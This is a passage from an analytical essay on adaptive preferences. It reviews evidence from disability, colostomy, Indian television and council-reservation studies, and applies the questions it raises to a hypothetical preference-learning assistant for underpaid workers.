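D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 if not. P is the share of the previous three years in which they were disabled. For someone who has just become disabled, P is 0, so the effect on satisfaction is α₁. For someone who was also disabled throughout the previous three years, P is 1 and the effect is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. For a moderate disability, the estimated effect was −0.407 at first and −0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266 = −0.196 later, so people had recovered about half of the loss in satisfaction. For a severe disability, the estimated effect went from −0.600 to −0.406, a recovery of about a third.

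The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British and German surveys and found that happiness barely recovered after people became disabled. The larger of his two studies followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after the disability began. Across the two studies, happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations.

Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical method probably explains the disagreement, though they aren't sure. Their estimates compare each person only with themselves at other times. When they used a method that also compares different people, which is closer to what Lucas did, their evidence of adaptation disappeared. People who become disabled tend to be less satisfied beforehand, at about 4.8 compared with 5.3 for people who aren't disabled. When they are compared with other people, this earlier difference can look like a lasting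 effect of the disability.

The choice of sample also affects the estimates. When Oswald and Powdthavee included only people who had answered every year, the estimated recovery from a severe disability rose from about a third to more than 60%. Analyses of the same survey can therefore find anything from almost no adaptation to a great deal. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* used later British data on 9,543 people who developed a long-standing illness or disability, and found that their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both fell sharply and then partly recovered.

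Poorer people may initially lose more well-being after a misfortune such as disability. In an American survey of people near or past retirement age, *Health, wealth, and happiness* found that wealth held before a disability protected people from some of the loss of well-being. If deprivation made people better at coping with misfortune, we might have expected poorer people to lose less.

Oswald and Powdthavee wanted to know about adaptation partly so that judges could set compensation. Suppose a judge wants to restore the well-being that a claimant had before an injury. In a simple version of their model, the payment c must satisfy:

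v(z + c) = v(y) + D

Here y is the claimant's old income, z is the support they now receive from elsewhere, v turns income into well-being, and D is now the well-being that the disability still takes away. As the claimant adapts, D shrinks, and so does c. Two people with identical injuries would get different amounts if one coped better.

### Has the person changed, or the scale?

All of these studies assume that people use the rating scale the same way every year. A disabled person might start answering with other disabled people in mind, so that a 5 means something different from before. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that people who had been disabled for a long time still reported lower satisfaction, which they wouldn't if they had fundamentally changed how they used the scale. But a partial change is still possible, and it could explain the partial recovery they found. Their stronger reply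 is that scores on a questionnaire about symptoms of mental distress also recovered. These are still self-reports, but people have less room to change their standard when the question is about a specific symptom.

Health researchers call this problem response shift, and they usually divide it into three parts. Recalibration, or a standard change, is a change in what the numbers mean to a patient. Reprioritisation is a change in how much different parts of life matter to the patient. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the patient thinks the question is about, as when "health" comes to include peace of mind. Someone who wants to know only whether a treatment worked will treat recalibration as measurement error, but the other two may be real changes in the person.

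Reprioritisation can change how a person ranks options. Suppose Ana gives the bus 2 out of 10 for speed and 8 for comfort, and the train 9 for speed and 4 for comfort. If speed counts for 70% of her overall score, the bus gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 and the train gets 7.5. If years on the bus reduce the weight of speed to 30%, the bus gets 6.2 and the train 5.5. She now prefers the bus, though her ratings for speed and comfort haven't changed.

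The simplest way to look for recalibration is the "then-test", in which patients re-rate their earlier state by their present standards. Ana rated the bus 3 in her first year and rates it 7 today. If she now rates the first-year bus 7, the researcher concludes that the bus hasn't improved and that a change in her standard accounts for the whole 4-point rise. If she rates it 3 again, the researcher concludes that the bus has improved by 4 points.

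The then-test depends on memory. Its critics argue that people often can't recall how they felt years ago, so they infer it from how they feel now and how they think they should have changed. A patient who believes that an operation must have helped may remember being worse beforehand than they were. In the then-test, this error would look like a change in the patient's standard.

Structural equation models avoid asking people to remember. They treat the answers to several questions as signs of one hidden quantity, such as health:

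answer = τ + λ × health + error

For each question, τ is the level the answers start from and λ is how closely they follow health. The researcher fits the model to answers from two dates and checks whether τ or λ changed for any question. A change in τ suggests recalibration, and a change in λ suggests reprioritisation. A question that starts reflecting health, or stops reflecting it at all, suggests reconceptualisation.

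Suppose patients answer questions about pain, tiredness and climbing stairs, and λ is 1 for each. A year later, the average answer about tiredness has risen by one point and the others haven't moved. The simplest explanation under the model is that health is the same and patients have become more lenient about tiredness. But if all three answers rise by one point, the model's estimate of health rises, even though a general lowering of standards would produce exactly the same data. The method can therefore detect recalibration only if some of the questions are unaffected. It is most likely to miss people who have adapted to a hard life as a whole. It also uses averages, so changes in the answers of patients who have become stricter can cancel out changes in the answers of those who have become more lenient.

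A change in τ needn't come from the patients' standards either. If a hospital had given the patients better beds, they might really be less tired but in just as much pain. External evidence would help with both problems. If patients took a timed walk at each interview, researchers could see whether climbing stairs had become easier or whether patients had only started describing it that way.

### When television and women leaders reach the village

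Tracking people over time can show that their answers changed, but usually many things in their lives changed at once. A new option that reaches some places before others allows a cleaner comparison.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied what happened when cable television reached villages in India. They used survey interviews with the same 2,700 households in 2001, 2002 and 2003, drawn from 180 villages across four states and Delhi. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages in 2002 or 2003. They compared how individual women's answers changed in those villages with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. They allowed for income, age, education and the possibility that different kinds of village were already changing at different speeds.

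In the year that cable arrived, women accepted wife-beating in fewer situations, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more say in matters such as health care and large purchases. Fertility also fell, and more young girls enrolled in school. If these results are right, attitudes that seem to have formed over a lifetime can change within months.

*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reanalysed the data. It reproduced most of the published figures but found no effect on women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the women in the survey.

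Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found a problem with the result about violence, which combined women's answers about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife. According to the original article, one of these was that the wife's family hadn't given the jewellery or money the husband expected. About 80% of the women in Tamil Nadu appeared to approve of a beating in that case, compared with 3.1% in a national survey. But the survey team had changed the question because of a recent dowry murder, and interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. This question contributed more than any other to the effect of cable, while answers about three of the other situations showed no effect. Without the altered question, the overall effect was smaller and only marginally significant. It disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women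 who rejected beating in every situation.

The result about women's say in decisions held up better, at least as the original study measured it. Iversen and Palmer-Jones note that some of the questions about decisions are ambiguous, because a woman who decides everything herself may just have a husband who does nothing. They also warn that the survey may have been too small to detect modest effects reliably, which would make it more likely that some of its significant results are flukes. The evidence that television changed women's attitudes is therefore weaker than it first seemed, and it applies mainly to women who had been to school.

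Even a solid effect would be hard to classify. Television showed these women how other people live but gave them no new job, law or place to go, so a change of mind would fit Baber's view that they had lacked information at least as well as the view that they had adapted. Some of them may also have kept their opinions and learned from television which answers sound respectable to an interviewer from the city. The absence of an effect on uneducated women is just as ambiguous. They might have adapted more deeply, watched less, or found the programmes difficult to follow.

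Women's leadership of village councils is a better test because West Bengal chose at random which villages would reserve the leader's post for a woman. A 1993 amendment to India's constitution had reserved a third of these posts for women. In a study published in 2012, the economist Lori Beaman and colleagues surveyed 8,453 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, in 495 of the state's villages about their hopes for the adolescents' education, marriage and work.

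In villages that had never had a reserved post, parents had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters, and boys had higher ambitions than girls. In villages that had reserved the post for two terms, these gaps were 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gap in schooling between girls and boys had disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework. The researchers found no sign that young women's job prospects had changed, so they think the leaders mattered mainly as role models.

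This is strong evidence that the options girls can see affect what they hope for, but weaker evidence that girls elsewhere have adaptive preferences. By the end of two terms, a twelve-year-old had lived under a woman leader for most of her life. Her ambitions may always have been higher than those of girls in other villages, so the difference could have arisen without any girl changing her mind. The comparison still indicates what girls in the other villages would probably have wanted if they had grown up with a woman in charge, which is close to what Khader's third condition requires.

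### When an option disappears

If people adapt to lost options, their attitudes should also change when somebody takes an option away. The psychologist Kristin Laurin reported three field studies of this in 2018. She surveyed people in the days before and after a change they knew was coming: San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property, Ontario's ban on smoking in places such as restaurant patios, and Donald Trump's inauguration as US president. In each case, people viewed the new situation more favorably just after it took effect than just before.

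A day or two isn't long enough to discover that life without bottled water is pleasant, so learning is an unlikely explanation. People also knew about the changes beforehand, so the news itself can't explain the difference. The difference appeared once the changes became real, so it looks like a small, fast version of what happened to the fox.

The smokers' memories also changed. Before the ban, they recalled doing about 15% of their past smoking in the places it would cover, but afterwards they recalled only about 8%. They seem to have made the loss feel smaller by remembering that they had never smoked much in those places. That is a problem for the then-test, which depends on people remembering their earlier lives accurately, and it suggests that someone like Ana might sincerely say that she never cared for trains.

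These constraints were mild, and most of the people affected had plenty of alternatives. Their situation is very different for an office worker who comes to accept a drinking fountain than for a woman who comes to accept hunger. The German poverty data suggest that people may continue to mind a large loss for years. Laurin's studies also measured attitudes over days, so they don't show whether the more favorable attitudes lasted, or what would have happened if the authorities had lifted the bans.

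### What movement can prove

A new option can create a desire as well as reveal a suppressed one, so a woman who begins to want something once she can have it may not have wanted it all along. Few people wanted a smartphone in 1990, for example, and they weren't suppressing a desire for one.

How quickly people take up a new option is some evidence of whether they already wanted it. Suppose a transport agency gives free train passes to 100 people in Ana's suburb. If 60 take the train on the first morning, most of them probably already wanted to. If five take it on the first morning and 60 are taking it three months later, the other 55 may have learned to like it. But they may also have spent those months finding out whether the pass worked, or waiting to see whether their neighbours got into trouble for using it.

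Taking the option away again should be more informative. By Elster's reasoning, a liking for the train that only tracks its availability should fade when the pass expires, while one that came from experience should last. But adaptation may be quick in one direction and slow in the other. Ana may have taken five years to lose interest in the train. If she still wants it a month after the pass expires, her new preference may be based on experience, or a month may be too short for her to adapt again. In the British income data, people similarly got used to gains much more readily than to losses.

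The new option can also change the person in ways that last after the option is withdrawn. A girl who stays at school because the village has a woman leader will still be able to read after a man replaces that leader. If she also keeps her ambitions, that doesn't show her mother's lower ambitions were never adaptive.

If someone has been deprived since childhood, researchers can't compare her preferences with those she had before. Panel studies need data from before the loss, and Elster's idea of a preference that switches back requires an earlier preference. Nussbaum's narrower definition is easier to apply here, because it depends only on whether a person has had a capability and whether she wants it. Otherwise, researchers must look at other people, as Beaman and colleagues did, and assume that the deprived group would have turned out like the comparison group. Random assignment makes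 that assumption reasonable for villages, but it can't show what any particular girl would have wanted.

### A randomised test inside a preference-learning system

The operator of a preference-learning system can decide who sees which options, so it could run this kind of experiment more easily than most researchers. The charity with the wage assistant could give some workers a real caseworker who files claims for free, keep everyone else's service the same, and then withdraw the offer. This design would follow the same workers as their options changed, whereas the earlier design for testing deployed systems compared people with different histories at one time.

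The charity would have to assign the caseworker to whole workplaces at random, because workers talk to each other. Lena filed her claim when a colleague won, so if the colleague had a caseworker and Lena was in the comparison group, the experiment would count her change of mind as something that happens without one. Using workplaces has a price, since people who work together tend to resemble each other. With m workers at each workplace, the sample carries less information than the same number of unconnected people by a factor of:

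1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people at the same workplace. With 20 workers at each workplace and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 1,000 workers would give the charity about as much information as 345 unconnected ones. The cable television study had a related weakness, because its results depended on only 21 villages.

The charity would also need to stop training the assistant on new ratings until the experiment ended. Otherwise, ratings from workers with a caseworker would change the answers everyone else received, and the two groups would become more alike.

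It would take the same measurements before the offer, during it, and some months after it ended:

- how often workers choose the guide to claiming wages (x) over the budgeting tips (y)
- how often they give y a thumbs-up when it appears alone
- how many use the caseworker, and how soon
- how much of their unpaid wages they recover
- which answers they choose on subjects the caseworker doesn't deal with

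The last of these helps to separate a change in wants from a change in what is practical. A worker with a caseworker has an obvious reason to choose x, even if her wants haven't changed. But suppose she also starts choosing a guide to making her landlord fix the damp over tips on living with it. The caseworker doesn't handle housing, so something more general has changed, either what she wants or what she thinks she can get.

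Suppose that after three months 60% of the choices in the caseworker group are for x, and 45% in the other group. The offer has then raised the share choosing x by 15 percentage points. If 30% of the workers used the caseworker, and the offer affected nobody else, the effect on those who used it would be 0.15/0.30, or 50 points. The 15-point figure doesn't depend on that second assumption, which is doubtful because seeing a colleague get her money back could raise the hopes of workers who never met the caseworker.

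What happens when the offer ends would help to distinguish the explanations:

| Choices in the caseworker group | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Move to x at once, then back to y when the offer ends | Workers wanted the money throughout and chose what was practical, or their wants follow what is available |
| Move to x slowly and stay there | Workers learned to value claiming, or came to believe that it works |
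| Stay with y throughout | Workers have a settled preference for y, or never trusted the caseworker |

The first row contains both constrained choice and the fox, and behaviour alone won't separate them. The charity would need to ask workers before the offer whether they minded losing the wages. Those whose choice was constrained would say yes, while those who had adapted would say no and then use the caseworker anyway. Reported satisfaction is therefore useful here, because the charity can compare it with what workers do when their options change.

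Workers who have been underpaid since their first job would still enter the experiment with no earlier preference on record. The charity could collect one by recruiting people in their first week at an employer known for underpaying and following them from then on. But some would come from families where nobody had ever been paid properly, and might already expect very little on their first day.

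## When are satisfied people in poor conditions right?

An outsider who thinks someone is too satisfied with a bad life may have misjudged that life. Measuring the person's satisfaction and living conditions more precisely won't show whether the outsider or the person is wrong. Disabled people know this problem well, because many non-disabled people regard disability as one of the worst things that could happen to them and think a disabled person's contentment needs a special explanation.

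### The disability paradox

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. They call this a paradox because most outside observers think such people live undesirable lives, but it is a paradox only if the observers are right. Nearly half did not describe their lives as good, so the group was not simply giving cheerful answers whatever their situation.

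The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects, in most cases, the explanation that the contented interviewees had adapted, which could be used to defend the observers. *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her book, contrasts two views of physical disability. On the "bad-difference" view, disability tends to make a life worse even when everything else is equal. On the "mere-difference" view, which she defends, it makes a person physically unusual but does not by itself make their life better or worse. She accepts that disability can involve real harms, some of which would remain in a much more inclusive society, and that it can combine with other things to make a particular person's life worse.

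Barnes argues that the appeal to adaptation assumes what it should prove. Suppose a woman deaf from birth says she has no wish to hear. Barnes reads Nussbaum's approach as holding that a disabled person lacks a basic good such as bodily health. The woman's contentment then looks adaptive, so it can't count as evidence on the disputed question of whether people can live well without hearing. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh 2019) quotes Barnes as saying that to make this diagnosis, we already have to assume that disability is "somehow bad or suboptimal".

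*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) describes similar circular reasoning in how Nussbaum arrives at her list of central capabilities. The list is supposed to reflect what people agree on after careful reflection. But if only people who value the items on it are counted as having reliable preferences, everyone who disagrees is excluded and agreement is guaranteed.

Barnes also thinks the same reasoning would dismiss too many people. In the 1950s, most people considered it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and they could have explained away any gay person's happiness as adaptation. Given this record, Barnes believes that quick dismissals of disabled people commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives someone's word less credit because of prejudice.

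Marsh agrees that the dismissals are often wrong but finds these arguments weaker than they look. Someone who thinks that deafness is bad for a person and that being gay is not can doubt Anita, a deaf woman in one of his examples, without also doubting gay people. Bigots could copy this reasoning, but that doesn't make it wrong in every case. Marsh adds that Barnes's argument from past mistakes could prove too much. It seems to require us to believe hermits who say that having no desire or capacity for friendship is just another way of being different, and many people would resist that.

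Marsh is right that the sceptic can be consistent. But the sceptic's case then depends entirely on her other reasons for thinking that deafness is bad. Adaptation can explain why Anita would be content if deafness were bad for her, but it does not support the claim that it is.

Marsh also thinks disabled people have more authority on some questions than on others. Anita is a very good judge of whether she is happy and values being deaf. But if she says she would have been no better off with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has never lived. A hearing man who is sure he would be miserable if he were deaf has the same problem. Claims about disabled people in general are harder still to judge, because their testimony is mixed. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose disorder makes her bones break easily, as saying that the disorder itself is not good, however much wisdom or love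 comes from living with it. He also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

A star rating resembles the first kind of statement. When Ana gives the bus five stars, she is an authority on whether she is satisfied with it, but she isn't claiming anything about how it compares with a train she has never taken. If an operator interprets her rating as that comparison, the error is the operator's.

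### What former patients think

People who have lived both with and without a condition might seem to be the ideal judges of it. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 95 people with a colostomy and 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, restoring normal bowel function. It compared both groups with 567 members of the public recruited online.

They used a method called the time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to spend the rest of it in good health. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe the version that colostomy patients answered. The patients imagined having 120 months to live, and the median patient would have given up 18 of them to be rid of the colostomy. The value of a month with a colostomy, if a healthy month is worth 1, is then:

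(120 − 18)/120 = 0.85

Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did. Their answers were close to those of the public, most of whom presumably knew little about colostomies.

This looks like good evidence for the outsider, because former patients know what a colostomy is like and no longer need to make peace with it, so they may see what current patients can't. Smith and colleagues suspect instead that former patients misremember the experience. As in the then-test, they may be inferring how they felt from a theory of how they must have felt.

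Other research on patients' memories is divided. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women's recollections of their earlier lives were significantly worse on seven of ten scales than their reports at the time. Their average score for how well they managed work and daily activities had been 72 out of 100, but they later recalled it as 41. However, *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* found that patients who had a hip or knee replaced remembered their health before the operation as only slightly worse than they had reported then, and the difference was not statistically significant. Faulty memory could therefore plausibly explain the colostomy results, but we can't assume that it does.

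It is also possible that both groups of colostomy patients are right, because they had different experiences. Former patients had colostomies that turned out to be reversible, and many probably expected this from the start. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation. Of these, 41 had been told that surgeons could later reverse it.

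| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied over time, while those who could hope for a reversal did not, although symptoms troubled the two groups about equally. Only 33 patients supplied ratings at both the start and the end. The study also could not assign patients to the groups at random, though anatomy mostly determines whether a colostomy is reversible. If the result holds, former patients may correctly remember spending months waiting for their old lives to resume, while people with permanent colostomies correctly report that they have adapted to living with one.

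Like the fox, the patients made peace with their situation only when they had no way out of it, but they still wanted what they couldn't have. The median current patient would have given up a year and a half of life to be rid of the colostomy. Current and former patients therefore agree that life is better without one but disagree about how much better. Current patients' good moods are real even though they want a reversal, so an observer would be mistaken to infer from the moods that they don't want one, or from the wish that the moods are fake.

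Loewenstein and Ubel looked for signs that such moods might not be genuine. In one study, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. Half heard that the call came from their clinic, and the other half thought it was a general survey of people in the area. Both halves reported the same satisfaction with life, so patients did not seem to be exaggerating their satisfaction for their doctors. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people spent a week carrying devices that beeped at random moments and asked about their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

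Another study checked for a change in standards. People with diabetes or emphysema, a lung disease, rated their own condition and 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and an unpleasant boss. They used the scale in the same way as healthy people but ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the other items than healthy people did, which a lower standard can't explain. The patients could have adapted or learned what the illness is really like.

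Doctors' opinions help separate these explanations, because doctors can learn about a condition without having to adjust to it. Boyd (1990) reported that physicians and surgeons who specialised in rectal cancer valued life with a colostomy more highly than did patients who had received radiotherapy and had no colostomy. The doctors resembled patients with a colostomy in this respect, which favours learning as the explanation, although surgeons may want to think well of the results of their own operations.

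Health professionals are less reliable at judging which problems matter most to patients. In *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems*, 156 health professionals predicted which problems most affected patients' quality of life. Nearly 80% chose having to change the bag often, which was not among the seven problems in a scoring system developed from patients' own answers. When the professionals ranked possible responses to those seven problems, half of the professionals matched the patients' rankings poorly. A checklist of bad living conditions could be wrong in the same way, by giving most weight to whatever looks worst from outside.

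The evidence therefore supports current patients' reports of how their lives feel, but it doesn't settle how much worse off a colostomy makes them. Loewenstein and Ubel think that people care about more than their moods. Healthy people gave higher estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation after researchers led them to think about how quickly feelings fade. But a similar exercise had no significant effect on how much of their lifespan people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. People may want the use of their legs because of what it allows them to do, even if they expect to be happy without it.

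### Three ways to misread a life

An outsider can also misunderstand what a person is choosing, before even considering whether the person is happy. Khader describes three such mistakes, which the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

Begon calls it "psychologizing the structural" when an outsider sees someone make the best of a bad situation and concludes that she likes it. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon mentions women who choose genital cutting because they need it to marry, and need to marry to have an income and a place in society. Such a woman may dislike the practice as much as the outsider does. We can infer from her choice that she prefers cutting to poverty and isolation, but not whether she would still choose it if she could marry without it.

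Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake readily. A survey in *Adaptive Preferences* asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence, and they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. Yet Vasanti, the woman in Nussbaum's book whose husband beat her, left him once she had somewhere to live.

The second mistake Khader describes is to look at one good and miss another that the person is protecting. In her example, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV because refusing would anger him and could endanger her income and physical safety. An outsider who saw only the risk of HIV might think that she didn't value her health or couldn't stand up for herself. The reviewer finds the example odd because the woman may be pursuing a single good, staying alive, by accepting a distant danger to avoid an immediate one. But the outsider is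 wrong about her on either reading.

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and believes the girl will survive only if she marries a man with money. The thesis argues that clear cases like this are not adaptive preferences, because the term should refer to something in a person's psychology. That seems right, and it would make these cases constrained choices. If the family had enough food, the mother would have no reason to arrange the marriage.

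Begon applies Khader's point to Sen's widows in Singur. A widow who ate little may have cared more about feeding her children than herself, or may have expected them to look after her later if they grew up healthy. Since nothing else in her life was likely to change, going hungry might have been the best choice she had. This is a good explanation of why a widow would eat less, but a less convincing one of why almost none of the widows said they were ill.

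The third mistake is to take an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one. An outsider who sees having one's own home as a mark of independence might classify a grandmother in a crowded family house as deprived, although she would be lonely anywhere else. Begon gives the example of an asexual person who thinks that sex is unimportant and that their life is going well without it. A list of central capabilities could include opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A monk might give up these opportunities while agreeing that they are valuable, but the asexual person doesn't think they are valuable and may be right about their own life.

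Better data on living conditions would not prevent these mistakes. Health records could show that a woman is malnourished, but not whether she lacks food, is saving it for her children, or is fasting.

### Hidden resistance

The economist Bina Agarwal raised a related objection to Sen in a 1997 article on household bargaining. Sen had suggested that women in very traditional families might have little sense of their own interests as distinct from the family's. Agarwal replied that a woman who obeys in public may know her interests well but lack the power to act on them openly. She pointed to women in rural South Asia who hid savings from their husbands, secretly sold small amounts of grain, or kept animals with relatives or neighbours so their husbands wouldn't control the income.

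What looks like self-sacrifice can be a form of insurance. Agarwal found that many women in India gave up their share of the family land to their brothers. A woman whose marriage fails may have nowhere to go except her brother's house, and she is unlikely to be welcome there if she has taken him to court over land. An outsider who overlooked this might think the women had come to believe daughters deserve nothing. Agarwal concluded that such women needed greater bargaining power far more than a clearer idea of what was good for them.

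The main evidence that Jayamma had adapted is that she didn't protest at the kiln, where she could not afford to lose the work. She was less compliant where resisting carried less risk, refusing domestic service and seeking a widow's pension. These actions suggest that she had some sense of what others owed her, though they don't prove that she wanted a loader's job.

Agarwal argues that silence is compatible with resistance, but someone determined to find resistance could then claim to find it in any silent person. The women with hidden savings are convincing examples of resistance because researchers found the savings. Khader also recognises that a person can resist in one part of her life and adapt in another. For example, a woman might hide money from her husband and still believe that he should eat first.

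Ratings could also hide resistance. Suppose an employer installs an assistant on its workers' phones and might be able to see how they use it. A worker could give a thumbs-up to every tip about living on her wages, then use a friend's phone to look up how to claim the rest of what she is owed. Her ratings would be useless as evidence of what she wants, even though her preferences had not adapted to her pay.

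### How common is adaptation?

If most contented people in bad conditions had adapted, outsiders could reasonably be suspicious of all of them. Baber thinks that few have, but there seems to be no good estimate. The largest body of evidence concerns a related idea in social psychology, system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. It holds that people are motivated to see their society as fair. In 2003, Jost and colleagues suggested that disadvantaged people might sometimes feel this most strongly, because they suffer under a system they also take part in and could relieve the conflict by deciding that the system is legitimate. Jost and colleagues reported, for example, that poorer Americans were more likely to think that large differences in pay are necessary.

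Mark Brandt tested this prediction in 2013 using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, which together covered 151,794 people. He compared groups by characteristics such as income, education, social class, race and gender to see whether lower-status groups had more trust in government and more confidence in institutions. On average, they usually had less, or there was practically no difference. He also found little evidence of the predicted effect in places with more inequality or more civil liberties, where the theory gave reasons to expect it.

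Defenders of system justification theory reply that they never expected disadvantaged people to always support the system more than others do. Jost has argued that they would do so mainly when they aren't focused on their own interests. Jojanneke van der Toorn and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who felt powerless were more inclined to see authorities and inequality as legitimate. Trust in government is also an imperfect measure, since someone can despise politicians and still think the rich deserve their money.

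Later studies measured views of fairness more directly. In 2017, Luca Caricati analysed data from 36 countries and found that people with more social advantages were more likely to think incomes were fairly distributed, the opposite of the prediction. In a 2020 study of China, Li and colleagues found that people with less income and education were more supportive of the system, but people who saw themselves as having low status were less supportive. Some poor people may therefore accept their society partly because they don't see themselves as near the bottom of it.

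People's beliefs about whether their situation is legitimate can differ from what they want. Lena could believe her employer is stealing from her and no longer want the money, or think her pay is fair and still want more. These studies are evidence against the view that deprived people are generally resigned to their lot, but we can't use them to estimate what share of satisfied people have adapted.

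That share matters a great deal to anyone building a detector. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's satisfied users have adapted, and that a detector classifies 80% of people correctly, both among those who have adapted and among those who haven't. For 1,000 satisfied users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not adapted | 180 | 720 | 900 |
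| All | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 people flagged have adapted, or about 31%. The detector would be wrong about more than two-thirds of the people it singled out, because there are nine times as many people for it to be wrong about. In general, if p is the share who have adapted and a is the detector's accuracy for both groups, then:

share of flagged people who have adapted = ap/(ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

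If half of satisfied users had adapted their preferences, about 80% of the people flagged by the same detector would be true cases. That share would fall to about 4% if only 1% of satisfied users had adapted.

A second test would help. If it were also 80% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 64 people who had adapted and 36 who hadn't would fail both, so the share who had adapted would rise to 64%. But two tests for adaptation are likely to make the same mistakes. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she has no money might look adapted in both her answers and her behaviour.

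The errors may also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose that 100 of the 900 people who haven't adapted are disabled, and that the detector wrongly flags 60 of them because it treats disability as a bad condition. If it wrongly flags 120 of the other 800, it still makes 180 mistakes and is 80% accurate overall. Suppose also that another 10 disabled users have adapted and the detector catches 8 of them. Only about 12% of the 68 disabled people flagged would then have adapted, and an operator who checked only the overall accuracy would not notice.

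The 10% and 80% figures are both invented. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers would need a group of people already known by some other means to have adapted their preferences, and evidence from choices, surveys and changing options rarely establishes this for an individual.

### When an outside judgment is defensible

A blood test can show that a woman who calls her health good is severely anaemic. She may not have known, and she would probably agree that anaemia is bad for her, since it exhausts her and could kill her in childbirth. A hearing test can show that Anita is deaf, but she has never denied it, and no further test would show that deafness makes her life worse. Outsiders can judge the anaemia more confidently because they can point to a harm without relying on their own idea of a good life. The same is true of much of what poverty does to people, such as hunger, untreated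 illness and early death. Other things that surveys count as deprivation, such as not having a car, are sometimes more like Anita's deafness.

Outsiders should also apply the same reasoning to themselves. Marsh points out that the psychological processes that help disabled people adjust are at work in everyone. Most people get used to disappointments and overlook many minor troubles, so someone who discounts disabled people's happiness for this reason should also doubt her own. An operator could similarly check a detector by running it on comfortable users. A banker who works until ten every night may have stopped wanting to see his children before they go to bed. If the detector never flags people like him, it may be detecting poverty or unfamiliar habits rather than adaptation.

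Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. A widow in Singur may have been right that feeding her children first was best for her, given her situation, but that would not mean she was owed less food or medical care than a widower who complained more. An official could insist on her share without deciding whether she had deceived herself, which the evidence may not show. Begon thinks we need some such idea because a society that took all contentment at face value could ignore mistreatment whenever nobody complained.

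The distinction still requires some view of what people are owed, and Barnes's worry about circular lists applies to that view too. The distinction is also hard to build into a preference-learning system, because a reward model produces a single score, which doesn't separately represent what people are owed.

Wrongly doubting that someone is satisfied can harm her, but so can wrongly believing it. Terlazzo warns that a theory that wrongly discounts someone's preferences as adaptive risks discounting her as a moral agent too. Marsh argues that the pain and disrespect wrongful doubt can cause are a reason to lean towards trust when we are unsure. This argument is persuasive for Anita, who loses little if people believe her, but less so for the widow, who may go without treatment if people believe she is well.

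People who think that someone has adapted should be able to say beforehand what would prove them wrong. If Jayamma had accepted a loader's job, as Baber predicted, that would have counted against Nussbaum's view of her. If she had refused one without fearing a penalty, that would have counted in its favour. If an observer would have called her acceptance an awakening and her refusal a sign of deeper adaptation, neither choice could have changed their mind.

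## What should a system do when it suspects adaptation?

Suppose the wage charity suspects that one of its users has stopped wanting her unpaid wages. Her employer has underpaid her for six years, and she always chooses budgeting tips over a guide to claiming the money, while newer colleagues choose the guide. The charity could take her choices at face value, offer her help with the claim again, give her ratings less weight, or insist on telling her about her rights. The best response depends partly on how much harm each option would do if the suspicion were wrong.

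The imaginary detector described earlier wrongly flagged 180 people for every 80 it got right. At that rate, a response does more good than harm overall only if it helps each worker who has adapted at least 2.25 times as much as it harms each worker who has not. One sentence about a free caseworker could easily meet that condition. Refusing to give budgeting tips to someone whose rent is due probably could not. (This sum assumes that a benefit to one worker can make up for a harm to another, which some of the proposals below reject.)

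### Taking people at their word

The charity could keep training the assistant on expressed satisfaction. Terlazzo thinks we owe people recognition as authorities on their own good, and Marsh thinks the pain of being wrongly doubted is a reason to lean towards trust. Neither reason requires that contented people are always right. If the worker has weighed up a claim and decided against it, she gets the help she asked for without anyone second-guessing her. If she has adapted, her employer keeps the money, and her ratings train the assistant to give other workers the same tips.

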